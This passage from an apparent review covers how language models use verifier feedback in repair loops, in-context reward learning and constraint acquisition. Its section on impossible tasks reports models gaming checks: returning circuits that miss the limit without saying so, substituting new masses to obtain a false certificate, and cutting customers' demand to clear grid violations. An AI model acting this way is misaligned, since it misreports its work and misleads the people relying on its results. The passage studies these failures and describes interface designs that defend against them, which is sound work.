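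Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *AnalogPortBench*, ran the missing control with newer models. In each task, the model must adapt a working analog circuit to a different manufacturing process, often with a lower supply voltage. Of the 54 tasks, 50 have a known solution. After a failed attempt, the model received every measured value with its limit and the electrical state of each transistor, but no diagnosis. The table compares up to three successive attempts with this feedback against the best of three fresh attempts.

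| Model | Solved, fresh attempts | Solved, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 30% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 52% |
| GPT-6-sol | 20% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8% | 18% |
| GPT-6-luna | 12% | 12% |

Five of the six models did better with feedback than with an equal number of fresh attempts. For the two strongest models, most of the gain came on the 28 hardest specifications. With feedback, GPT-6.1-sol solved 13 of these and Opus 5.5 solved 12, while each solved 2 with fresh attempts. Rajabi and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens.

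Other work finds no such advantage. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that a reliable external verifier improved results on reasoning and planning problems, but that a model could also do well without criticism if it made many guesses and the verifier picked out a correct one. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) concerns formulas that approximate derivatives on a grid while preserving certain exact identities. Among proposals made after a failed one, the verifier accepted 20 of 42 refined proposals (48 per cent) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45 per cent).

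These results are consistent once we account for how often a fresh attempt succeeds. When nearly half of fresh proposals pass, drawing another takes little compute and works well. When the target is so narrow that fresh attempts almost never hit it, as with an exact word count or a demanding circuit specification, telling the model how far it is from the target is much more useful. The model must still be able to turn that feedback into a good edit, and GPT-6-luna may have gained nothing because it could not.

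A model that does well on first attempts will not necessarily be good at repairing its answers from feedback. *SciDesignBench* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) tested seven models on design tasks from 14 scientific fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at designing from scratch in one attempt, but Claude Opus 4.6 was best after 20 rounds of simulator feedback. Success stayed below 68 per cent even with feedback. Anyone choosing a model for repeated repair should therefore test it with repeated feedback.

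### When a checker certifies the wrong design

When a user asks for a design that is impossible, a model in a feedback loop has to report that or keep failing. Rajabi and colleagues included four such circuit tasks and ran each three times at each of two levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task infeasible in 10 or 11 of 12 attempts, depending on the level. GPT-6.1-sol was just as good at repairing feasible circuits but declared the task infeasible in only 1 or 2 of 12 attempts. In the rest, it tended to return a circuit that missed the limit without mentioning it.

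Their simulator would at least have caught the failure. Vyas and Stoev describe something worse, in which the checker approves an answer to an impossible request. One of their goals states that two black holes have masses of 36 and 29 times that of the Sun, and asks the model to verify that their chirp mass is 50. The chirp mass, which governs how the orbit shrinks as the pair gives off gravitational waves, is

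M_c = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

The chirp mass for the stated masses is 28.1, so the correct response is to refuse. But the first version of the checker required the model to supply the masses together with the claimed result. A model could submit two masses of about 57.4, for which the chirp mass is 50. The engine's arithmetic would be correct, but its certificate would be for a different pair of black holes. The instruction not to change the masses was in the prompt, which the checker could not read.

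Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 runs on three goals of this kind, with five runs per goal. Across all 25 impossible goals in the five fields, it obtained two false certificates and Llama 3.3 70B obtained one, so the weakness was concentrated in problems where the model could easily substitute new inputs.

The remedy is to decide who supplies each quantity. Vyas and Stoev divide them into three groups:

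- The program takes the quantities that the goal fixes from the goal itself, and the model cannot change them.
- The model chooses only the free design variables.
- The engine calculates the quantity under test from the other two, and accepts no value for it from the model.

This arrangement provides no way to submit a different pair of masses. Vyas and Stoev saw no false certificates in 80 runs on impossible goals, including some with a fault they had deliberately put into the engine. The interface design is the stronger reason for confidence, since 80 runs alone could not exclude a rare failure. A drawback of the restriction is that the model sometimes stalled without giving a verdict. The guarantee covers only the engine's equations, so a drug particle that satisfies the engine's theory of stability may still clump in the laboratory.

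The same fault can arise in both running examples. If the site-plan assistant submits the plot boundary along with the garage, it can pass the 3-metre check by moving the boundary. The program should read the boundary from the land register and measure the distance itself. In the voltage example, even if the program calculates the voltage from the generator settings, the model can still pass an unsafe output if it also supplies the line data. Lowering the resistance from 0.05 to 0.03 would reduce the calculated voltage at 10 megawatts to 1.049, which would pass the check.

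### Repairing faults in a power network

Rojas and colleagues tested a longer repair loop on simulated electricity networks with 14, 30 and 57 buses. Their GridDebugAgent uses GPT-4o and has tools for changing generator settings, switching lines and reducing customers' demand. After acting, it runs a power-flow simulation and checks for remaining violations. It stops when the network is secure or after 50 iterations.

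In one successful run, disconnecting a line left two buses at voltages of 1.07 and 1.09, above the limit of 1.05. The agent lowered the voltage settings of two generators to 1.05, ran the simulation again and found no violations. Overall, the agent fully repaired 17 of 39 scenarios, and the total number of violations fell from 497 to 237. It repaired 8 of 13 scenarios on the smallest network, 6 of 13 on the middle one and 3 of 13 on the largest. The average number of tool calls rose from 13.0 to 42.5 as the networks grew, and Rojas and colleagues attribute the lower repair rate on larger networks to the agent exhausting its iteration budget.

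GPT-4o without the loop repaired 3 of the 39 and left 475 violations. But it could propose only one action and had no simulator, so the difference combines the effects of feedback, extra attempts and access to tools. These repair rates are also weak evidence of what a current model would achieve.

The simulator determined whether a repair counted, so an agent could not raise its score by falsely claiming success. A repair counted if the simulation found a solution and no limit was broken. Because agents were allowed to cut demand, an agent could clear an overload by disconnecting customers and still receive full credit. If keeping customers supplied is part of the goal, the verifier has to check that too.

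### Why a successful repair is not yet transfer

All these studies score a model on the same problem that received the feedback. In the exact-length tests, GPT-5.6 Sol got the word count and phrases right in 5.2 per cent of first drafts and almost always after revision. The model did not see transcripts from other cases, so repairs in one case could not improve the first draft in the next. Even with those transcripts, an instruction to delete seven words would apply only to the draft that received it.

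In most of these loops, the model had little to learn about the rule itself, because the prompt already included the word count, circuit specification or design goal. The feedback measured how far the answer fell short. A simulator's report of an excess of 0.02 at one bus mainly helps the model correct that bus, whereas if a planning officer mentions an unfamiliar 3-metre rule, the model could also apply it to the next plot.

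Feedback can also reveal new criteria that don't help with other questions. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models answer 1,000 questions in fields including law and mathematics, then told them which items on a marking checklist they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose by 79.7 points to 98.4 per cent by its fifth answer. Without such feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points. But each checklist applied to one question and was also used to score the answer. The model was therefore correcting its work using part of the marking scheme, which would not help it with the next question.

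The transcript of a finished repair can serve as the feedback in the transfer test described earlier. If the verifier will always be available once the model is deployed, the number of revisions on each new problem is worth recording along with the first proposal. A model that has carried the constraint over should need fewer revisions than one that starts the same problem without the transcript.

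## Whether a bare rejection teaches the model anything

Most verifiers in the repair experiments reported what was wrong and by how much, but many systems return only a bare rejection, such as a score of 0 or the word "wrong". In several experiments from 2026, models became more likely to repeat a failed answer after a bare rejection. If the site-plan assistant draws a garage 1.8 metres from the boundary and reads only "rejected", it could likewise become more likely, rather than less, to submit the same drawing again.

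### Two predictions

Reinforcement learning is training that makes high-scoring actions more frequent. Suppose a model gives answer a, which earns the score r, and its answers score b on average. The simplest training step is

θ′ = θ + η (r − b) ∇log π_θ(a | task)

If the step is small, it changes the log-probability of a by approximately

η (r − b) ‖∇log π_θ(a | task)‖²

The squared term cannot be negative, so the sign of r − b determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely, and an answer that scores below average becomes less likely. If a frozen model does something equivalent in context, adding a rejected answer and its low score to the prompt should also make that answer less likely.

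If models imitate the prompt, however, including a rejected drawing makes them more likely to produce it again, whatever its score. Models learn to continue text, and text often repeats itself, so a passage that has appeared once in the context becomes more likely to appear again.

Even a perfect learner gets little information from a rejection it expected. A verdict carries log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the learner gave that verdict beforehand. If one of 77 labels is correct and all are equally likely, "wrong" carries log₂(77/76), or about 0.02 bits, while "correct" carries about 6.3. A rejected setback can be much more informative. Suppose the learner knows that only the setback can fail, and considers minimum setbacks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres equally likely. A rejection at 2.5 metres carries one bit because it leaves only 3 and 4, and an acceptance at 3.5 metres then shows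 that the minimum is 3.

### Wins count for more than losses

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude-1.2, an early Anthropic model, play slot machines. It visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each and chose between two machines, each of which paid 0.5 dollars or nothing. The prompt listed its past choices and winnings. To describe how the model learned, they fitted a formula from psychology to its choices:

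V_new = V + α (r − V)

V is the payout that the player expects from a machine, r is what the machine paid, and the learning rate α is the share of r − V that the player adds to V. The fitted rate was 0.86 for outcomes better than expected and 0.08 for worse ones. A player with these rates who expects 0.25 dollars will expect 0.465 after a win but still 0.23 after a loss. After one win, the estimate would fall back below 0.25 only on the eighth loss in a row.

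The same asymmetry appeared in seven other models, including GPT-4, and people show a weaker version of it. The asymmetry depended on how the prompt described the game. When the prompt revealed what the machine Claude-1.2 had not chosen would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. When the prompt attributed a choice to someone else, the model learned equally from wins and losses. A builder could therefore try presenting a rejected plan as someone else's, although the study did not test designs.

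Discounting losses may be reasonable in these games. Even a machine that pays 75 per cent of the time produces a loss on a quarter of plays, so one loss is weak evidence against it. Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks to do well at these games, and those networks developed the same asymmetry. A verifier that measures a drawing gives the same verdict on it every time, so randomness is not a reason to discount its rejections.

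### Keeping or dropping the failures

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested a harder problem, with feedback that was always correct. In Banking77, a model read a bank customer's question and named its topic without seeing a list of the 77 possible topics. CLINC150 is a similar test that covers more subjects and has 150 topics. After each answer, the model received a message marking it correct or wrong, with the words "You can do better!" if it was wrong. The model then received a different question.

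The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on held-out questions after about 10,000 such episodes. In the "full history" columns, the prompt contained as many recent episodes as would fit. In the "random tenth" columns, each stored episode had a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each prompt.

| Episodes kept | Banking77, full history | CLINC150, full history | Banking77, random tenth | CLINC150, random tenth |
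|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 15–16% | 9% | 17% | 25% |
| Correct answers only | 65% | 84% | 66% | 81% |
| Correct and wrong answers | 18% | 17% | 46% | 58% |
| Wrong answers only | 6% | 8% | 21% | 21% |
| Both, without verdicts | 3% | 6% | 31% | 39% |
| Both, with verdicts swapped | 10% | 10% | 28% | 45% |

With the full history in the prompt, keeping the model's wrong answers cut accuracy on Banking77 from 65 to 18 per cent. A perfect learner would gain little from a "wrong" that excludes one topic in 77, but reading it would never make that learner less accurate. Wrong answers alone taught the model almost nothing even in the random-tenth condition, where accuracy rose by 4 points on one test and fell by 4 on the other. With 500 test questions, differences of that size could be chance.

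In the random-tenth condition, true verdicts still gave 15 to 19 points more than no verdicts, and most of that benefit probably came from the word "correct". With the failures removed, the context is a list of solved examples, as in ordinary few-shot prompting, except that the model had to find the right answers itself.

Because these scores come from new questions, they measure transfer. Monea and colleagues also replaced the topic names with meaningless codes, so that a model could not guess them from their wording. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a third set of questions rose from 1 to 62 per cent when the system kept only correct answers. Without the verdicts, the models did not improve. A frozen model can therefore learn an arbitrary convention, such as a local numbering scheme, from pass-or-fail verdicts if it sometimes guesses right and the system keeps those answers.

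### The case for in-context reinforcement learning

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest positive claim. Its method gives a model the same task repeatedly and adds each answer and its numerical reward to the prompt. The instructions alternate between trying something different from the earlier answers and building the best possible answer from the high-scoring ones.

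In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers to make 24. With this method, GPT-4.1 solved 90 of 100 puzzles within 50 attempts. It solved 49 with independent attempts, 47 with Self-Refine and 44 with Reflexion, the two methods of written self-criticism from 2023. GPT-4.1 produced the rewards by rating its own steps, without an outside verifier. In a creative-writing task, an automated judge preferred the method's stories to Reflexion's in 59 per cent of comparisons. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini did about 20 per cent better with the method than with the alternatives.

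Results in competition mathematics were more mixed. On problems from the Harvard–MIT tournament, Qwen3-32B scored 33 per cent with a list of scored attempts in the prompt, against 23 per cent with Reflexion. With the model's reasoning mode on, both methods scored 60 per cent, and on AIME, another competition, the model scored 80 per cent with the list against 83 per cent with Self-Refine. Models that already reason at length may have less to gain from such a list.

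To test whether the rewards caused the gains, Song and colleagues removed parts of the method. Results worsened when they set every reward to 0 and when they kept only the last three attempts. Asking for varied answers without showing any rewards also did much worse, which suggests that the gains did not come from variety alone. However, these comparisons track the best answer so far, which can improve even if the typical answer does not. Setting every reward to 0 also labels successful attempts as failures, so it does more than remove information.

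In a further test, the model had to write the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training ended, so it could not have known their contents. The reward measured how many of the real abstract's words it had produced. Independent attempts and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the scored history brought gains over 200 attempts. A numerical reward can thus convey facts that are not in the weights. But this reward rose a little with every correct word, so the model could tell which changes helped, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict on a site plan stays at "fail" until every condition holds.

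*Reward Is Enough* concludes that reinforcement learning "emerges" while a model is in use. It reports that 597 of the model's 2,048 attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the network draws on, attended either measurably more or measurably less to high-scoring answers. About 102 heads, or 5 per cent, would do so by chance. The network's attention evidently varies with something connected to the reward, but this correlation cannot show how much the reward changes the next answer.

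### Replacing true rewards with false ones

If rewards teach the model, false rewards should mislead it. Kwon and colleagues tested this with raw attempts and their scores, without summaries or reflections. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For the programming problems, the reward was the share of tests the program passed.

In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B worked repeatedly on 40 tasks from each benchmark, for 50 attempts on the programming problems and 10 in ScienceWorld. The prompt showed up to ten earlier attempts, with rewards in one of four forms:

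- true rewards
- flipped rewards, so that the best attempts appeared to be the worst
- random rewards
- no rewards at all

The model scored clearly higher with true rewards than on fresh attempts, and it did about as well with random rewards or none. Flipped rewards lowered its scores slightly on the programming problems, but the scores stayed well above those of fresh attempts. The model therefore gained something from its past attempts that did not depend on being told which ones were good.

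The experiment rules out a large effect of true rewards but not a moderate one. On HumanEval+, scores were 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with no rewards, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.6 points lower to 13.0 points higher. The other comparisons on programming problems have similarly wide intervals.

The second experiment kept the same five past attempts in the prompt in every condition and changed only their rewards. Six models each tackled 30 problems from each programming set, which makes 360 task-model pairs. Kwon and colleagues called a pair reward-sensitive if true rewards beat random rewards, flipped rewards and fresh attempts. Only 14 pairs (3.9 per cent) qualified. In another 133, true rewards beat fresh attempts but not both kinds of false reward, and in the remaining 213 the scored attempts brought no improvement.

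The figure of 14 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would come first by luck in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or 49. The much lower count suggests that many conditions tied, and the definition counts a tie against the reward. Conditions may have tied because the model passed every test under all of them, and such problems cannot show whether rewards help. The 213 pairs without improvement also provide little evidence about the effect of rewards, though they show that five scored attempts often help no more than starting afresh.

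### Measuring the pull of a remembered attempt

Kwon and colleagues then measured directly whether a low reward makes the model avoid an attempt. Let M be a memory of ten attempts, a* one of them, and M∖{a*} the same memory with that attempt taken out. The leave-one-out difference is

Δ(a*) = log π_θ(a* | task, M) − log π_θ(a* | task, M∖{a*})

with each log-probability averaged over the tokens of a*. A positive value means that showing the attempt makes the model more likely to write it again. If the model learned from rewards as reinforcement learning does, Δ should be negative for a bad attempt with its true score.

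They calculated this for the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring attempts at each programming problem, again with Qwen-3.5-9B. They also generated 500 new programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the attempt, ignoring superficial differences.

| What the prompt contained | Δ, lowest-scoring | Δ, highest-scoring | Replays of lowest | Replays of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
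| No attempts | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| This attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Every reward set to 0 | 0.407 | 0.147 | 2.3% | 1.7% |

Suppose that, without the bad attempt in its memory, the model would give each of that attempt's tokens a typical probability of 45 per cent, a log-probability of about −0.80. Showing the attempt without a reward adds 0.416 to the log-probability, which raises the typical probability to 68 per cent. Showing it with its true low reward adds 0.360, which raises the probability to 64 per cent. The low reward therefore cancels only 0.056 of the 0.416, or 13 per cent. It would have to cancel more than the full 0.416 to make the model less likely to write the bad program than if it had never seen it.

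Kwon and colleagues estimate that rewards have about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt. They base this on the largest departure from the condition without rewards, the 0.058 added by flipping. The difference between calling the attempt the worst and calling it the best is 0.114, or 27 per cent of the effect of showing it. By either measure, the attempt's presence matters more than its label. Kwon and colleagues give no margins of error for these values.

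The model's behaviour followed the same pattern. With no attempts in the prompt, 16.3 per cent of its programs matched one of the ten in the memory. When it saw the ten without rewards, 34.3 per cent did. True rewards reduced this to 30.5 per cent, and labelling every attempt a failure reduced it to about 27. The all-failure condition is the closest to a run of bare rejections, and its result is more encouraging than the log-probabilities. The failure labels removed between 31 and 39 per cent of the extra copying, depending on which of two sets of runs is used. The rest remained even though the prompt showed a score of 0 for every one of these programs.

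An attempt's position in the prompt could matter more than its reward. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best attempt to the end of the memory, the model repeated it in at least 13 per cent of its programs, up from 3 per cent. Copying a good program does no harm, but when a loop has produced only rejections, the model has no good program to copy.

### How far the finding reaches

A model can often judge a program without seeing its score, because it learned a lot about code in training. If it can recognise the better of two programs by reading them, a true score adds little and a false one does limited damage. Monea and colleagues used meaningless topic codes, which the model could not judge this way, so the verdicts were essential. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which made little use of the rewards in a ScienceWorld run but learned the codes only when it had verdicts. The tasks therefore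 probably explain more of the disagreement than the models do. A setback that a council chose resembles the codes, whereas a voltage limit that the model could calculate is closer to the programming problems.

The form of the verdict also matters. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with phrases from "failure" to "success". Flipping these labels hurt the model more than flipping the numbers had, which suggests that it could interpret words more easily than numbers. The word "wrong" may therefore affect the model somewhat more than a 0. With reflection, where written summaries replaced the raw attempts, only about 12 per cent of programs matched an earlier attempt, fewer than with no memory at all. But these summaries, like feedback that names the violation, contain a diagnosis, so the result does not extend to bare rejections.

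Smaller models can be more prone to repeating a failed attempt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Each saw a failed tool call (a command to another program) and the resulting error message. Together, these multiplied the odds of each token in the failed call by 2.8 on average. The models' probability of choosing the failed call from four candidates rose from 6 to 54 per cent. To separate the effect of the call from that of the error message, Gumaan also paired the call with a neutral message that did not indicate whether it had worked. The call's presence accounted for 83 per cent of the effect, so the error message did little to make the models less likely to repeat the call.

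Gumaan made those failed calls by altering correct ones, and a model would seldom have written them unprompted. In deployment, a verifier rejects what the model has just proposed. Gumaan (2026) examined this difference in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, using failed moves in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. A move's log-probability after the failure depended only weakly on its log-probability before, with a slope of 0.18. At that slope, a gap of 5 units between two moves would shrink to about 0.9. Unlikely moves therefore became more likely, and moves that the model was about to play became less likely. Even so, when the models always picked the most probable token, they repeated 38 per cent of the moves they had been about to play.

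This levelling may also explain why Kwon and colleagues found a larger pull for the worst attempts than for the best. Their model was less likely to write the worst attempts to begin with, so the probability of writing them had more room to rise after the model saw them. In the games study, however, only four of the eight models clearly became more likely to repeat failed moves, and Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to. The increase occurred for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost the game.

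None of these experiments measured how much failed attempts draw the strongest current models back to the same ideas. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and three mid-range commercial models, and they note that models above 100 billion remain untested. McFadyen and colleagues did use frontier models in their resubmission experiment, and telling the models whether their answers were correct raised scores on some benchmarks. That gain need not mean that the models avoided rejected ideas, because scores can also rise when a model stops changing an answer it has been told is right.

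### What the two results say about constraints

Song and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues agree that a history of scored attempts can beat fresh attempts, but they disagree about whether the scores matter, even on ScienceWorld, which both used. On ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini, judged the effect of rewards by the best result so far, and compared true rewards with zeros. Kwon and colleagues ran two models of 8 to 9 billion weights, scored each attempt individually, and compared true rewards with flipped, random and missing ones. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Running GPT-4.1 mini with flipped and random rewards would show whether model strength is the reason.

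The positive result suggests that a capable model can improve a design over dozens of attempts if the score rises as the design gets closer to meeting the constraint, for example by counting the buses whose voltage is within limits. It does not show that the model will respect those limits on another network. Song and colleagues started each puzzle, story and experiment with an empty history, so they measured only how well the model repaired its attempts at a single task.

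The negative result is a reason not to treat improvement as proof that the verdicts had any effect. If the site-plan assistant violates the setback less often after seeing ten plans marked "accepted" or "rejected", it may only be copying the plans' general form. Swapping the marks and running the held-out plots again would test this. If violations stay equally rare, the assistant is not using the verdicts. Kwon and colleagues did not try a rule that the model could learn only from the feedback, so the outcome can't be predicted from their findings. When they filled the memory with attempts at a different problem, the average score on MBPP+ was 0.12, compared with 0.25 for attempts at the same problem. Raw attempts that help with one program may therefore be of little use for the next.

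The results of Monea and colleagues suggest keeping accepted plans in the context and leaving out rejected ones. But accepted plans alone can't pin down a numerical limit. Accepted garages at 3.2, 4.5 and 6 metres give the assistant safe examples to imitate, but they show only that the limit is no higher than 3.2 metres, so it could be 1 metre. An assistant that copies these plans will comply on most plots, but it may still report that a garage cannot fit where there are exactly 3 metres to spare. Finding the limit itself requires rejections just below it, and rejections are the kind of example these models used worst.

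## What the feedback should say

If the planning officer writes "at least 3 metres from the boundary" on a rejected plan, the assistant no longer has to search for the limit. The more possible rules a message excludes, the more work it saves. For an ideal learner, we can calculate the saving by counting those rules, but frozen models don't always use the feedback they receive.

### Counting the rules that remain

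Suppose the setback could be any of 64 figures, from 0.1 to 6.4 metres in steps of 0.1. If each verdict is only yes or no, n verdicts can form at most 2ⁿ different sequences. To tell the 64 possible rules apart, each must produce a different sequence, so 2ⁿ must be at least 64. No strategy can therefore guarantee finding the rule in fewer than six rounds.

Six rounds are enough only if every proposal halves the remaining rules. The assistant would have to try a garage at 3.2 metres, then one at 1.6 or 4.8 metres depending on the verdict, and so on. If the town permits only one of 64 roof colours, halving is impossible, as it was with the 77 banking topics. The search then takes about 32 rounds on average.

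A message that names the rule can take 64 forms, compared with two for a verdict. It can therefore carry log₂ 64 = 6 bits, as much as six verdicts on perfectly chosen plans, so one rejected plan is enough to identify the rule. The table shows what an ideal learner could conclude from feedback on a garage 1.8 metres from the boundary when the true minimum is 3 metres.

| Feedback | Setbacks still possible | How many |
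|---|---|---|
| "Rejected" | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 46 |
| "Too close to the boundary" | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 46 |
| "1.2 metres too close to the boundary" | 3.0 m | 1 |
| "The minimum is 3 metres" | 3.0 m | 1 |
| The same plan, with the garage moved to 4.5 m | 1.9 to 4.5 m | 27 |

The first two rows differ only if the plan could also have failed for another reason, such as its roof height. In that case, a bare rejection leaves all 64 figures possible. The assistant can work out the limit from the size of the violation only if it knows what the number measures and where the garage stood. A correction, like any accepted plan, shows only how high the limit could be. If the officer also lowered the roof, the assistant can't tell which change mattered.

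Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, tested how well a small frozen model, Qwen3-4B, uses different forms of feedback. In one task the model recommended films to a simulated user with hidden preferences, and in two others it had to identify a hidden object. The feedback was the task's original sentences, a yes-or-no verdict, or a standard label for the missing requirement, such as "year = 80s". With the whole history in the prompt, the model succeeded in these shares of 100 runs:

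| Task | Original sentences | Verdict | Named requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | 17% | 27% | 40% |
| Invented objects | 12% | 43% | 100% |
| Everyday objects | 43% | 84% | 100% |

Named requirements also worked best when the model used Reflexion or Self-Refine. The original sentences did worse here than verdicts, which is odd because they contain more information. Their wording may explain this. In the film task, "The recommendations are not from the 80s" means that the user wants films from the 80s, and in a separate experiment Li and colleagues explained this convention to the model in the prompt. However, Self-Refine did far better with sentences than with verdicts on both object tasks, so it is unclear which of those two forms works better.

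### TRACE: testing a rule before relying on it

Naming a rule helps only if the name is correct, and a program can misread a user's sentence and name the wrong rule. Li and colleagues therefore designed TRACE, an algorithm that treats every named rule as a suggestion. It assumes that the user has K *latent constraints*, which are requirements not stated in advance, and that a list of H candidate rules includes all of them.

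1. Start with no accepted rules.
2. Choose a candidate, preferring one that earlier feedback has named. If there is none, choose at random.
3. Generate an answer that satisfies the candidate and every accepted rule, and show it to the user.
4. If the reply contradicts any of these rules, discard the candidate and return to step 2. If the reply only mentions another missing requirement, add that requirement to the suggestions and keep testing.
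5. If a fixed number of answers draw no contradiction, accept the candidate and return to step 2.
6. When the budget or the list of candidates runs out, return an answer that satisfies all accepted rules.

The sets of accepted rules form a tree, in which each branch adds one candidate. In a run that Li and colleagues print in full, the user wanted television sports programmes from the 1980s. TRACE first tried the rule "films", which the first reply contradicted. TRACE then tried "television", "80s" and "sport", showed 15 lists of titles for each, and accepted all three. It used 45 of the run's 46 rounds to confirm requirements that the first reply had already mentioned.

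The repeated tests protect against accepting a wrong rule by luck. If each test has probability q of contradicting a wrong rule, the rule survives m tests with probability (1 − q)^m. For q = 0.3, that is about 17 per cent after 5 tests and 0.5 per cent after 15.

#### The two bounds

Li and colleagues proved upper bounds on how many candidates TRACE must test to find an acceptable set of rules with high probability. If the feedback doesn't name violations, the bound is of order H, because the program may have to work through the whole list. If it does, the bound is of order K/p_ext, where p_ext is the minimum probability that a reply refuting a wrong candidate also reveals a true requirement that is still missing.

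Take 100 candidates, 3 latent constraints and p_ext = 0.5. The orders are then 100 without names and 3/0.5 = 6 with them. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal here. The full expressions, for a failure probability of at most δ, are

H × ln(2K/δ) without names, and (64/p_ext) × (K + ln(4/δ)) with names.

For δ = 0.1 they give 410 and 857 candidates, so at this size the guarantee is weaker with names. Names help when there are many more candidates, because with 10,000 the first figure rises to about 41,000 while the second stays at 857. Both figures have to be multiplied by the number of tests per candidate.

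In practice, names helped much sooner. Li and colleagues had TRACE guess a three-position colour code, and added colours to increase the number of candidate rules from 9 to 60. The average number of candidates tested rose from 9 to 51 without names and from 4 to 18 with them. The success rate fell from 100 to 74 per cent without names but stayed at 99 per cent or more with them.

The bound with names has two strict conditions. The program must never extract a false rule, and every wrong candidate must conflict with the true requirements. Decades meet the second condition, since a film from the 80s is not from the 90s, but minimum distances don't. A garage at 5 metres satisfies both the true 3-metre rule and a false 4-metre rule, so the officer would never object, and TRACE could accept the false rule. Its plans would then comply with the law but waste part of the plot.

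#### Results with correct and false names

On the film task, RecMovie, TRACE satisfied 73 per cent of simulated users when it could show at most 20 lists of titles, and 86 per cent when it could show 60. The best prompting method with Qwen3-4B reached 42 and 48 per cent with the same named requirements and limits. But this comparison is between a program and a language model, because TRACE made no calls to a language model in these runs. It used ordinary code to recognise the set phrases in the replies and draw titles that fitted the rules.

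The comparison with fresh attempts is more informative about the frozen model. When Qwen3-4B produced 20 independent lists and a perfect judge picked the best, it satisfied 17 per cent of users, and with 60 lists it satisfied 21 per cent. With the same number of attempts, it satisfied more than twice as many users when the feedback named requirements.

Li and colleagues then replaced some of the named requirements with wrong ones of the same type, such as the wrong decade. They compared TRACE, with 15 tests per rule, against methods that accept every named requirement at once. The table gives results for the best of those methods.

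| Names replaced | TRACE | Accepting every name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Accepting every name worked badly even when the names were correct, so it is a weak baseline. A more useful result is that TRACE still satisfied 60 per cent of users when half the names were false, because the code that detected contradictions still made no errors. When Qwen3-4B replaced that code in the version without names, success dropped from 51 to 12 per cent. The same model was useful for suggesting rules in another test, so a builder with a model of this size can let it propose rules but should use code to detect contradictions.

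In a test of TRACE on 50 travel-planning requests, language models wrote the plans. With Qwen3-4B as the planner, TRACE accepted all the user's constraints in 84 per cent of cases, but only 16 per cent of the final plans passed every check. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted all the constraints in 86 per cent of cases, and 90 per cent of the plans passed. The weaker planner usually failed to write a valid plan even when its prompt contained the right rules.

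### LlmAcq: turning a complaint into a formal constraint

One way around that weakness is to have an ordinary program apply the rules instead of the model. In constraint programming, the user states a problem's constraints and a program called a solver searches for a solution. Many users can't write formal constraints but can recognize a bad solution. *Active Constraint Acquisition Using Large Language Models* (Mechqrane and Bessiere, 2026) presents LlmAcq, a system built for these users.

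The solver generates a complete example that obeys every constraint learned so far. If the user rejects it, they give a reason in a sentence, which a frozen language model translates into a formal constraint. The system adds the constraint only if the user confirms it. If the translation fails, the system shows parts of the example, roughly halving the suspect part each time, until the user's reply yields a constraint or the system has isolated a small combination of values to forbid. The system stops when no new example exists or the user has accepted ten in a row.

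Mechqrane and Bessiere tested LlmAcq with simulated users on logic puzzles such as Sudoku, in which no digit may repeat in a row, column or square. Using a Mistral model with about 7 billion weights, LlmAcq learned the rules of Sudoku after 53 questions on average, 21 of which asked only for confirmation. QuAcq2, an earlier system that accepts only yes or no, needed about 6,945 questions. Answering with a sentence takes more effort than answering yes or no, but it is very unlikely to take 130 times more.

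The saving depended on how general the sentences were. When the simulated user pointed out only the two cells that clashed, instead of the row they belonged to, LlmAcq needed 1,698 questions, and some runs ended with an incomplete set of rules. To find out what people really write, Mechqrane and Bessiere asked 12 students to explain what was wrong with ten Sudoku grids. None was as narrow as that simulated user. Simulated users who reused the students' sentences needed between 47 and 75 questions, with a larger Mistral model as translator. The slowest user often wrote that a digit appeared twice "on the same column" without saying which column.

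The best result came from feedback sentences that the researchers wrote, such as "In each row, all values must be distinct." With these, two rejected grids were enough to produce all 27 constraints. The other 37 questions were 27 confirmations and the ten accepted grids that ended the run. The model also needed a description of the grid in its prompt. Without one, it responded with a question about what a row was and learned nothing, even though Sudoku is well known.

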